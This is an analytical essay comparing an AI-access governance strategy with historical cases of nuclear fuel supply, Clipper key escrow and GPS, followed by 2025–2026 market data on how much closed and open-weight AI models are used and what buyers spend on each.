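The shortage arose largely because utilities ordered more fuel than they needed. Fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power, but a reactor is useless without it, so utilities that had to order eight years ahead ordered for every reactor they might conceivably build. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), an Energy Department official agreed that the reactors could never have used the fuel at the rate in the contracts. In 1975 the government let customers postpone or cancel orders without penalty, and it did not take new orders until 1978.

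In late 1974, the NSSM 209 Study Group's interagency report *U.S. Policy on Enriched Uranium* concluded that the United States had won safeguards from its customers because it was an attractive supplier, and warned that the gap in contracting was driving them elsewhere. But the administration wanted private companies to build the next plants, which would save the government $7–9 billion by 1985, and no company had firmly committed to building one. The government's policy of cheap, reliable supply therefore conflicted with its unwillingness to pay for new plants. A government that subsidised hosted AI for safety reasons could face the same conflict the first time its budget was tight.

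### New conditions on old contracts

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India said the explosion was peaceful. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India and demanded stricter terms from its other customers, including for contracts they had already signed. When talks with Japan and the European countries failed, Canada stopped their uranium shipments for about a year. It relented in early 1978, partly because the embargo had delayed more than $300 million in sales by its own industry.

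American policy tightened more slowly. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began examining sensitive exports more closely, which delayed licences. Many foreigners took this for a ban, and West Germany's research minister said it showed the need to become "as independent as possible from foreign energy sources". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required customers to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities, including those that used no American material. It also required American consent for reprocessing and directed the president to renegotiate existing agreements to match.

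The new law was meant to make exports predictable for countries that met its conditions. Other countries now needed a presidential exemption to get fuel, and Congress could overturn it. Neff and Jacoby point out that these were often the countries where confidence in foreign fuel would have done most to discourage a national enrichment plant. The two American aims conflicted because threatening to cut off fuel encourages a customer to depend less on its supplier.

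### Ambition, independence and fear of a cutoff

Montange says the closed order book forced foreign governments to develop competing plants. The dates don't support this for Urenco, and Eurodif also existed by 1972. Both projects began out of commercial ambition and a wish for national independence. No plausible discount would have removed those motives, because governments wanted an enrichment industry as well as the fuel.

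The unreliable supply still mattered, because a planned plant can fail for lack of customers. The rush of June 1974 shows that many European utilities would have taken American fuel even after their governments had committed to alternatives. By refusing or rationing those orders, the AEC helped its future competitors fill their plants and encouraged Urenco and Eurodif to expand well beyond their first plans. The Eurodif partners expected a world shortage and announced a second large plant in the mid-1970s, but lost interest once demand fell.

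Customers who left at the end of the decade gave up a lower price. The official who briefed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that six German reactors and one Spanish reactor had ended American contracts worth about $1 billion. The Germans switched to Urenco and the Spanish to Eurodif, although American enrichment cost $88.65 per SWU, $20–30 less than either charged. Switching added about $2–3 million a year to a large reactor's costs, a small premium for protecting an investment of hundreds of millions.

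That premium is a rough measure of *k*, the cost of being under someone else's control. The official accepted that the German government had pressed its utilities to support Urenco, in which Germany had a share, but he had also spoken to the utilities, and they worried about getting their fuel out of the United States. Licences for Europe usually went through smoothly, apart from one delay of three or four months after the 1978 law. Customers were paying to guard against a loss of supply, though no reactor anywhere had yet stopped for lack of fuel.

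By 1985 the non-communist world could enrich almost twice as much uranium as it needed. The American price for enrichment had risen far above its 1967 level, partly because the government had expanded its plants to supply reactors that nobody built, and partly because it owed more than $1 billion for electricity it no longer wanted. In 1984 the government promised to charge no more than $135 per SWU, while Urenco's costs were about $90. The last of the original American plants stopped enriching uranium in 2013, and a Urenco plant in New Mexico is now the country's main commercial supplier.

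Inspection continued after the monopoly ended. Urenco and Eurodif operated under safeguards, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliged most of their customers to accept inspection whichever supplier they used. From 1975 the main exporters also met to agree on common conditions. The United States lost much of its power to set terms alone, especially on plutonium, but most customers had moved from one monitored supplier to another. The equivalent for AI would be a customer leaving one closed provider for another with similar rules.

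Some of the consequences were much worse. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil both enrichment and reprocessing technology, which American companies could not offer. That year the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, went home with centrifuge designs. Pakistan used them to make material for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. America's allies had built their plants for ordinary commercial reasons, but the knowledge spread to states that no supplier would have chosen.

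### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than governments expected in the 1960s. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud attributes this less to cheap fuel than to American and Soviet protection of their allies, export controls, the threat of sanctions or attack, and a growing norm against acquiring the bomb. He also thinks that Atoms for Peace sped up the spread of facilities that can make bomb material.

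In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to begin a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. Fuhrmann argues that this is because civilian projects provide equipment and trained people, which make a weapons programme cheaper and more likely to work.

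Nicholas Miller studied nuclear energy programmes instead of agreements and reached a different conclusion. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), he found that countries with such programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller accepts that an energy programme adds technical capacity, but argues that it also restrains countries in two ways. First, it attracts attention, which makes other countries more likely to discover secret weapons work. Second, it makes sanctions more painful, because a country with expensive reactors has more to lose if suppliers cut it off, and the control strategy relies on this second effect.

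Both findings can be true. An agreement may cover a research reactor and training for scientists in a country that never builds a power station. Such a country gains knowledge without depending on foreign fuel. Matthew Kroenig, who replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), has argued in other work that the dangerous kind of help is help with sensitive technology such as enrichment and reprocessing.

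Neither study can fully separate the effect of civilian nuclear help from the reasons for seeking or giving it. A threatened government may seek help because it already wants the option of a bomb. Suppliers also chose their partners for political reasons. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009), a companion study of the same agreements, found very little sign that concern about proliferation decided who received help. If suppliers favoured friends with dangerous neighbours, they were helping the countries with the strongest motives to build weapons.

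Supplying fuel alone is probably safer than either dataset suggests, since a country learns little about enrichment by buying enriched uranium. India's bomb, by contrast, came from a reactor it could keep running after Canada withdrew.

### Fuel banks

A fuel bank is a reserve of enriched uranium for countries whose normal supplier cuts them off for political reasons. It is meant to let countries rely on imports safely without depending on any one government. The 1978 American law called for an international fuel authority with a similar purpose, but governments never created it.

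The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspection body, opened a uranium bank in Kazakhstan in 2017 and stocked it in 2019. Donors gave about $150 million for it. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for the first load of one large reactor. A country can buy from the bank only if it has lost its supply for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial, cannot find a replacement on the market, has a clean inspection record, and pays in advance. Buyers do not have to give up the right to enrich uranium. Russia keeps a separate reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk for the same purpose.

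No country has publicly drawn on either reserve, though a reserve can reassure countries that never use it. The market has had plenty of enrichment capacity, so most countries could replace a lost supplier without a reserve. A country that did draw on one would still need the uranium made into fuel for its particular reactor design, and few companies may be able to do that.

The countries most likely to want protection against a fuel cutoff may also trust it least. Iran joined Eurodif under the Shah and lent $1 billion towards its plant, but received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution, amid a long dispute with France over money and contracts. Iranian officials later cited this as a reason to enrich at home, though Iran's secret work on weapons suggests it was not the only reason. The United Arab Emirates instead gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with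 the United States, and it buys fuel for its reactors from several foreign suppliers. Its close security ties with the United States and access to a competitive fuel market probably reassured it more than an emergency reserve could.

### The same bargain for AI

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an AI agreement modelled on the nuclear one. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI systems and share the benefits with countries that have no advanced AI industry. They would also jointly keep advanced chips and large amounts of cloud computing away from non-member states that might undermine the agreement. The shared benefits could include subsidised access to hosted models, reserved computing capacity, help in adapting models to local needs, or cash. A member that broke the rules would risk losing access to hardware and software.

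*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between sharing the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. Any of these could depend on whether a country follows agreed safety rules. A country that expects a share of the benefits might also feel less pressure to race for its own advanced AI. But sharing technology could increase that pressure if it brings a lagging country close enough to think it can win.

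O'Keefe warns that a country could join an agreement to share chips and model weights, then leave and keep them, as India kept its reactor. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around shared access and then loses it may be worse off than if it had never joined, and that a supplier could use the threat of cutting off access to coerce it. They also warn about conditions that forbid a country from developing competing models or tie it to one company's cloud. The AEC's requirements contracts had a similar exclusivity clause, which customers accepted while supply was plentiful.

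The terms of joining also have to compete with what countries can already buy. In 1955 a country that wanted enriched uranium had to accept American terms. By January 2025, as Dennis and colleagues note, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries without any treaty. A government would accept inspection of its AI industry only in return for a large subsidy or something it could not buy. O'Keefe also expects competition from China, which may offer help with fewer conditions.

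The most basic objection is that people can copy a model's weights but not a tonne of uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that export cartels work only when members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, other countries can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. If open-weight models are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, few users will need what the cartel controls. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author add that AI has no clear equivalent of weapons-grade material. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is 3% or 90% enriched, but they have no comparable test for distinguishing safe AI from dangerous AI.

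The objection is strong against any plan that shares model weights, but weaker against one that shares hosted access, because access, like fuel, runs out unless the supplier keeps providing it. Nuclear knowledge was also easy to copy, as Khan showed, but Pakistan needed years of work and a large industrial effort to use what he had taken. Someone with a copied model needs only enough computers to run it.

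Hosted access also differs from fuel in how quickly a cutoff takes effect. Neff and Jacoby estimated that most major nuclear countries could have run their reactors for three to six years without new uranium, because of their stocks and the long time it takes to process fuel. A customer cut off by a foreign supplier would therefore have had time to negotiate or find another. A hosted model can stop working the moment its provider closes the account, which gives the provider more power and the customer a stronger reason to prepare a substitute.

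Nuclear suppliers could reduce that fear by letting customers stockpile fuel, which would keep a reactor running for a few years without giving anyone the knowledge to enrich uranium. An AI provider can't do the same so easily, because a customer's emergency reserve of a model would be a copy of its weights, which, unlike fuel, would never run out.

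## Key escrow and GPS: two government-backed defaults

In the 1990s the US government promoted two technologies that gave it some power over the people who used them. The Clipper chip encrypted phone calls in a way that let the government decode them. The Global Positioning System (GPS) provided a free navigation signal that the US military could make less accurate or block. Hardly anyone chose the Clipper chip, while almost everyone with a smartphone now uses GPS.

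Clipper and GPS each gave the government only part of the control that the AI strategy relies on. Clipper let it listen to calls, but not refuse a customer or disable a device after sale. The government could withdraw the GPS signal from a region, but it couldn't see who was using the signal. Clipper therefore shows how people react to being watched, and GPS shows how they react to the risk of being cut off, although the products also differed in price and purpose.

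### How key escrow worked

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number, called a key, and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. In key escrow, a third party holds a copy of the key. The Clipper chip went into a small box that connected a telephone to its handset. When two people with these boxes made a secure call, the boxes set up a new key for that call. Each chip also sent a copy of this key, encrypted with a permanent key unique to the chip.

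The government held each chip's permanent key in two halves, one at the Commerce Department and one at the Treasury. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the chip's serial number from the call, request both halves, and use them to decrypt the call.

In return, users got very strong encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, had designed Clipper's cipher with 80-bit keys. DES, the usual commercial standard, used 56-bit keys, so Clipper had about 17 million times as many possible keys for an attacker to try. Clipper was a good product for a company that feared competitors or criminals but didn't mind police access to its communications.

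The drawbacks of control were easy to understand. Froomkin (1996), in *It Came From Planet Clipper*, explains that police who obtained a chip's permanent key could decode both sides of every later call on that phone. Congress had not approved the rules for releasing keys, and the government could change them at any time.

### Buying the standard into existence

No law allowed the government to ban other encryption inside the United States. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described Clipper as a voluntary programme. The government hoped to make Clipper the standard by buying the equipment in bulk. People who wanted to make secure calls to federal agencies would then buy the same equipment, and large orders might lower the price until rivals struggled to compete.

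In 1992, AT&T announced a phone encryption device that used DES and had no escrow. *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions 1993), which the FBI's director sent to the White House in February 1993, set out a plan to buy 9,000 of these devices with Clipper chips inside. They would cost about $1,000 each, half the price of the secure phones that agencies already used, and money confiscated from criminals would pay for them. AT&T agreed to switch to Clipper and recalled the DES version, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze 2011), by Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T at the time. The government had persuaded AT&T to withdraw Clipper's most obvious rival, at a cost of perhaps $9 million.

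The government also used export rules to promote Clipper. American law treated encryption software as a weapon, and companies could rarely get a licence to export products with keys longer than 40 bits. The White House (1994) made an exception for Clipper products, which companies could sell in most countries.

The export rules had far more effect than the purchases. Many software companies didn't want to maintain a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, so they sold the weak one everywhere or left encryption out. Froomkin notes that Windows 95 came without encryption, and thinks the government at least gained time. By making the alternatives harder to sell, the rules delayed strong encryption for ordinary users by several years, but they didn't make those users want Clipper.

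### Who bought it

AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its devices by early 1996, including later models without escrow, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). US government agencies were the main buyers of the model that had only a Clipper chip. Blaze writes in his caption to the Flickr photograph *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that most of the units the government bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. Government purchases don't create a network of users if the government's own staff don't use the devices.

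AT&T's product range also weakened any network effect. One model contained both a Clipper chip and ciphers without escrow, which it could use when the phone at the other end had no Clipper chip. People could therefore make secure calls to its owners without accepting escrow.

Escrow did better where an employer could choose for its staff. The Defense Department adopted a related chip, on a plug-in computer card, for a messaging system it expected to have up to two million users. The NSA asked suppliers for 750,000 cards in a single order. Soldiers had little reason to object, since their employer already had a right to read their official messages.

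The public disliked Clipper from the start. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that only two of the 320 comments the government received on its proposal were positive. More than 50,000 people signed an electronic petition against it, a large number for 1994, and 80% of Americans opposed it in a CNN/Time poll that March. Companies including Apple, IBM and Microsoft also objected.

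### Which cause was decisive

The Clipper phone and the wider policy of key escrow probably failed for different reasons. The phone's price was enough to keep most people away, since a secure call needed a device at each end and a pair cost more than $2,000. Most people made calls without encryption, which cost nothing extra, and few seem to have felt they needed it. The models without escrow didn't sell widely either, so dislike of escrow can't fully explain the phone's failure.

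Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed on cost even if people had trusted it. By the 1990s ordinary computers could encrypt messages in software for almost nothing, while Clipper needed a special chip from a single supplier. Clipper had a high *k* and no low price to offset it. Its failure is good evidence that a small government order can't make an expensive product popular, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the government had given the devices away.

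In 1994 Blaze also found that users could get around the escrow system by modifying a device so that it kept the strong encryption but gave the government no usable key. NIST (1994), the federal standards agency, answered that escrow still met its basic purpose and that nobody had to use it. Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery Clipper's "final death blow". The discovery embarrassed the government, but users had no reason to fear the flaw, because it affected only the government's ability to listen.

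The policy also continued for another three years. The government dropped the special chip and proposed that private companies hold the keys. In October 1996 it offered to let software companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to build products with recoverable keys. Eleven companies formed an alliance to develop such products, and membership later passed fifty. But in September 1997 Jim Bidzos, whose encryption company RSA was a founding member, attacked the plan in the New York Times. It is unclear how many members ever meant to build the products. Because the government gave the benefit in advance, a company that only wanted two years of easier exports had good reason to join.

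For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin asked eleven people involved in the dispute why the government gave up on escrow. Most pointed to the technology industry's argument that foreign customers wouldn't buy products the US government could unlock. Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the administration's committee on encryption, called industry the biggest factor. The interviewees gave little weight to Blaze's paper, and most doubted that the court cases against the export rules had been decisive. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed and thought the court rulings and public anger mattered most.

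This is a small group remembering events from more than twenty years before, and some had reputations to protect. Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people, and most didn't reply. But the timing fits their conclusion. In 1997 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. Without other governments' support, American companies would have had to compete with escrowed products against foreign ones without escrow.

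An American software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 from 35 countries in 1999, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). These counts don't measure sales, so they show that customers could have switched to foreign products but not how many would have. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer when the policy began, told Jarvis and Martin that nobody had examined industry's claim closely. He thought foreigners might have accepted escrow if their own governments had held the keys. The fear of lost sales was enough to defeat the policy, whether or not it was justified.

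### Free encryption software

Anyone who wanted to avoid escrow could already do so. In 1991, Philip Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files, and it quickly spread abroad despite the export rules. But it was so hard to use that it remained a tool for enthusiasts. According to Baker, the NSA worried much less about PGP than about large companies building encryption into ordinary products, and it expected amateurs to make mistakes it could exploit.

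PGP, a free alternative, therefore took few customers from Clipper, but it weakened the case for the programme because the people the police most wanted to listen to could use it instead. Senator Patrick Leahy asked in 1994 whether any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code for which the government held the keys. Like an open-weight model, PGP was free to download but took skill to use. Most people ignored it, but those with a strong reason to hide their communications could learn to use it.

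By the end of 1997 the administration had stopped pressing for escrow. In September 1999 it announced that it would end nearly all limits on exporting encryption to ordinary customers, and the new rules followed in January 2000, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) records.

### What people accepted instead

Within a few years, hundreds of millions of people had moved their email to free services such as Hotmail and Gmail. The companies could read the messages stored on their computers and had to hand them over under a valid legal order. From 2007 the NSA collected data from large American internet companies through a programme called PRISM. Jarvis and Martin suggest that such access may have removed the need for anything like key escrow.

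Hosted email is a more encouraging precedent for the AI strategy than Clipper, because it resembles a hosted AI model much more closely than an encrypted telephone does. Users got a free and useful service, and the possibility that someone would read their messages was a side effect, whereas Clipper was best known for the government's key. People seem to accept a great deal of possible surveillance when a product isn't known for it.

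Trust in American technology companies dropped sharply after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed PRISM and other surveillance programmes in 2013. Companies responded by encrypting more data. In 2014 Apple and Google said that their phones would encrypt stored data by default, so that the companies could not unlock it for the police. The companies gave up some of their own control to keep their users, so few users had to leave.

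### A free signal with a deliberate error

GPS began as a military project in 1973. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver works out where it is by comparing signals from at least four satellites, and it sends nothing back. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised that civilians could use GPS for free. The system was fully operational by 1995.

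The military didn't want enemies to have its best signal, so from 1990 it made the public one worse. The method, called selective availability, slightly varied the timing of the signals. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so tiny timing errors can move a calculated position by many metres. Military receivers had keys that let them remove the error. Lopez, writing in the aviation magazine Flight International, puts civilian accuracy at about 100 metres with selective availability and 10 metres or better without it.

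Selective availability soon became a nuisance to the government itself. During the Gulf War the military switched it off because its own troops were using thousands of civilian receivers. Civilians also got around it by using stations at known locations to measure the error in the signal and broadcast corrections to nearby receivers. By 1996 the US Coast Guard was paying to provide ships with corrections for the error the military was adding.

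President Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) ended selective availability from midnight on 1 May. The military was still allowed to degrade or deny the signal in a particular region. According to the government's page on *Selective Availability*, the government made the change permanent in 2007 by deciding to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature.

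GPS had more than four million users in 2000, according to the White House fact sheet *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000). By 2023 more than five billion satellite navigation receivers were in use, mostly in phones. The end of selective availability contributed to this growth by making GPS more accurate, since an error of 100 metres can put a driver on the wrong street. But chips also became much smaller and cheaper, and American regulators required mobile phone companies to locate emergency callers, which led some companies to put GPS in their phones.

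### Why Europe and China built their own

The European Commission proposed Galileo, a civilian system under European control, in 1999. The Commission argued that Europe shouldn't depend on a signal that a foreign military could degrade or switch off, and it wanted European companies to have a share of a growing market. France's president, Jacques Chirac, warned in 2001 that without Galileo, Europeans would risk becoming "vassals" of the United States.

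In December 2001 the American deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, objected in a letter to European defence ministers that Galileo's planned signals could interfere with military uses of GPS. European governments approved Galileo's development a few months later, almost two years after selective availability was turned off. That change had given European drivers and sailors the accuracy they wanted, but their governments worried that the American military still controlled the signal. As with enriched uranium, governments decided to build a substitute out of ambition and a wish for independence, even though their access had not been cut off.

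China began work on BeiDou in 1994 and says its reasons were national security and economic development. According to a later Chinese military account, the army lost track of missiles it fired near Taiwan in 1996 and blamed American interference with GPS. Nobody outside China has confirmed this, and the project was already two years old by then. In 2003 China agreed to contribute €200 million to Galileo, but it got less influence than it had hoped for and concentrated on its own system.

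| | GPS | Galileo | BeiDou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The US military | The European Union | The Chinese government |
| Work began | 1973 | Proposed in 1999, approved in 2002 | 1994 |
| First satellite | 1978 | 2005 (test satellite) | 2000 |
| Worldwide service | 1995 | 2016 (initial services) | 2020 (completed) |
| Approximate cost | More than $10 billion to build | €10.5 billion budgeted for 2007–2020, including a smaller regional system | About $10 billion, according to press reports |

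The free American signal did deter private competitors. European governments had wanted companies to pay for most of Galileo's satellites and recover the money from users. Negotiations collapsed in 2007, partly because it is hard to charge for something users could get free from GPS. The EU then paid for the satellites itself. Its Galileo budget for 2007–2020 came to less than €2 a year per EU resident, a low price for a government that wants insurance against losing its navigation signal.

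### Receivers that use every system

Ordinary users never had to choose between these systems. GPS and Galileo share a frequency, and a 2004 agreement between the United States and the EU made their main civilian signals compatible. A modern phone usually receives GPS, Galileo, BeiDou and Russia's GLONASS at the same time. Using several systems at once costs the user almost nothing and gives better results, especially in cities, where tall buildings block some of the satellites.

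Governments used rules to speed up the adoption of alternatives to GPS. In 2010, Russian officials proposed import duties on phones that couldn't receive GLONASS. China has required BeiDou receivers in many trucks and buses since the early 2010s, and since 2022 new smartphones sold in the EU have had to use Galileo to help locate emergency callers. Few people noticed, because phone makers added support for these systems themselves.

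People therefore kept using GPS, but the United States lost much of its power over them. If the United States denied civilian GPS in some region today, most phones there would still work using the other satellite systems. To prevent this, the military would have to jam those signals too. The 2004 agreement was meant to let each side do this locally without disrupting its own military signal, but jamming requires equipment near the target. The United States still spends more than $1 billion a year on GPS, which is very useful but gives it much less control over other countries than it did in 1995.

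### Costs for users and risks for governments

Government control directly burdened every Clipper customer but placed almost no burden on individual GPS users. The United States might deny access to GPS during a war or a political crisis, but that risk matters much more to a defence ministry than to a driver.

Users of a hosted AI model can be monitored, as with Clipper, and cut off, as with GPS. The history of email suggests that low prices and convenience can outweigh concerns about surveillance for most people. Low prices and convenience do much less to offset the risk of a cutoff, because the officials who decide whether to build a substitute aren't the people who benefit from the low price. Europe and China each spent about as much on their own satellite navigation systems as the United States had spent on building GPS, even though their citizens already received the GPS signal for free.

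## Prices and market shares of hosted and open models

Closed models usually cost more than open-weight ones, so AI buyers often pay extra for the controllable option, unlike GPS users, who never had to pay extra for the signal that a government could switch off. Buyers' choices between closed and open-weight models help show how much business closed-model providers would have to win back for the strategy to work, and at what price.

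The best public evidence on prices and market shares comes from OpenRouter, a gateway that lets developers use hundreds of models through one API. A developer can switch from Claude to DeepSeek by changing the model's name in a request. OpenRouter passes on the prices set by the companies that run the models, adds a fee of about 5.5%, and publishes how many tokens each model processes.

### Paying more for closed models in 2025

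*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examines OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue, even though open models were far cheaper and scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science.

Summaries of the study give two different price gaps, both of which come from it. Some use the average for the whole period, when open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones, a sixfold gap. Others use the average prices for summer 2025, when closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23, an eightfold gap. Nagle and Yue don't explain why the summer gap is larger, but revenue fits the sixfold gap. Open models earned 4.18% of revenue on 20.67% of tokens, about a sixth as much per token as closed models.

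Open models are cheap partly because many companies sell access to the same model. In September 2025 a buyer could get DeepSeek-V3 from 16 hosts, but GPT-5 only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set the price.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was used far more than Alibaba's open Qwen 235B, although it cost $2.00 per million tokens instead of $0.18 and scored lower on tests of science and programming. After allowing for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open models were used 63–88% less than closed ones. The difference was less certain when they let the effect of test scores vary between open and closed models.

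Nagle and Yue list several possible reasons. Tests may miss qualities that matter in real work, such as reliability, and rewriting instructions tuned to one model takes effort. A large provider is also easier to sue than a small host. Some buyers were mistaken. For example, a few organisations told Nagle and Yue they feared that foreigners could intercept their requests to a Chinese model even if they ran it on their own computers. A preference based on a mistake like this can disappear once a firm tries the alternative, as it did for many Google users paid to try Bing.

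### How much use depends on price

Across all models on OpenRouter, price seems to matter little. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens by staff of OpenRouter and its investor Andreessen Horowitz, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. If subsidies followed the same pattern, halving the price of hosted models would increase their use by only 3–5%.

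A subsidy would probably do better than that, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more users, which hides the effect of price. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) therefore compared hosts that sold the same open model at different prices. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more use, double the roughly 0.55% they found when they ignored differences between models.

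Some of that response is automatic, because OpenRouter sends requests to cheaper hosts unless the customer chooses one. Changing hosts is also much easier than changing models, because the answers stay the same when only the host changes. Neither study measures how many users of open models would move to a closed one if it cost less, which is what a subsidy's designer would most like to know.

Open models' share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, by Demirer and colleagues' weekly count. Late that August xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap closed model for programming. Open models' share fell back to 25% by December, which the researchers attribute to xAI's models. A closed model could apparently win back business from open models if it was cheap and good enough at a popular task.

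The size of that swing is uncertain. Demirer and colleagues say elsewhere that the open share stayed below 30%, Nagle and Yue found 15–30% between May and September, and Aubakirova and colleagues put it at about a third by late 2025. The gain for closed models didn't last under any of these estimates.

### The reversal in 2026

Aubakirova and colleagues thought that the market had settled, with open models at about 30%. Within months this was out of date. Taboga counted weekly use of closed models from the four leading American laboratories, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

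| Week beginning | All models on OpenRouter (trillion tokens) | Closed models from the four laboratories (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four laboratories' traffic on OpenRouter nearly tripled between January and July, but their share fell because everyone else's grew almost sixteenfold. Total weekly traffic rose by 50.5 trillion tokens, of which 17% went to the four laboratories' closed models.

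This resembles the "fat cat" problem from the theory of switching costs. A subsidy meant to keep existing users on closed models would therefore have missed most of the change. It would have had to attract new work, such as automated tasks that nobody had thought worth the price of a closed model.

Some of the other 77% of tokens in July went to closed models from other companies. But *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026), by the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, reports a similarly high share for open-weight models, at 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be matched to a named model in the latest week it covers. The July week in the table may exaggerate the shift because it began four days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a large new model that many developers were probably trying out. However, data from another gateway show the same trend over several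 months.

### Volume against spending

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs its own gateway and reports both tokens and spending. The June figures below come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the July figures come from its next report, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. The August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

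| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average price of a closed-model token compared with an open-weight one |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Under 4% | About 10 times or more |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% | About 6 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | About 8 times |

Open-weight models had only 11% of tokens in April. In October, heise online (2026) reported that they had passed 70%.

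Closed models continued to receive most of the spending. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that in June Anthropic alone received 61% of spending while accounting for 32% of tokens. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*, Anthropic was still the top earner in July, despite charging more than its competitors.

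There is little sign that closed providers cut their prices in response. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price of a token on the gateway fell by 23.2% in August. But buyers had also moved towards cheaper, open-weight models, and that move alone would have lowered the average by about 23% if the average prices of open-weight and closed tokens had both stayed at their July levels. Together, the August figures suggest that buyers paid slightly more for a closed-model token than in July, and less for an open-weight one.

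Buyers seem to choose models according to how difficult the work is. DeepSeek went from under 1% of Vercel's tokens in April to second place in July, and Vercel attributes much of the July change to consumer products. Among personal assistants, Google's share of tokens fell by more than half in a month while DeepSeek's more than tripled. Demirer and colleagues had already found in 2025 that programmers used more capable models than people who wanted translations. The work that providers most easily lose to lower-priced competitors is therefore mostly work that a modest model can do.

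That is somewhat reassuring if the most dangerous uses need the most capable models, but spending and token counts are poor measures of danger. Spending gives most weight to expensive models, and token counts to models that produce a lot of text. Kimi K3, for instance, produced about 130 million tokens in a standard set of tests, compared with about 63 million for a typical model. A request for help with a weapon might need only a few thousand tokens and cost a few cents, so it would add almost nothing to either measure.

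### How easily buyers move

The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to a news report that Taboga cites. An individual developer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted programming cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. Savings like these can quickly repay the cost of switching, as in the earlier break-even example.

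Taboga lists what a buyer may have to rebuild after a switch, including saved conversations, connections to other software, permissions for automated tools, and the tests a firm uses to check a model's work. Most of this work comes from the products around a model. A chat subscriber or a user of Anthropic's Claude Code has more to rebuild than a developer who only sends requests through an API, which is a reason to expect slower switching outside the gateways.

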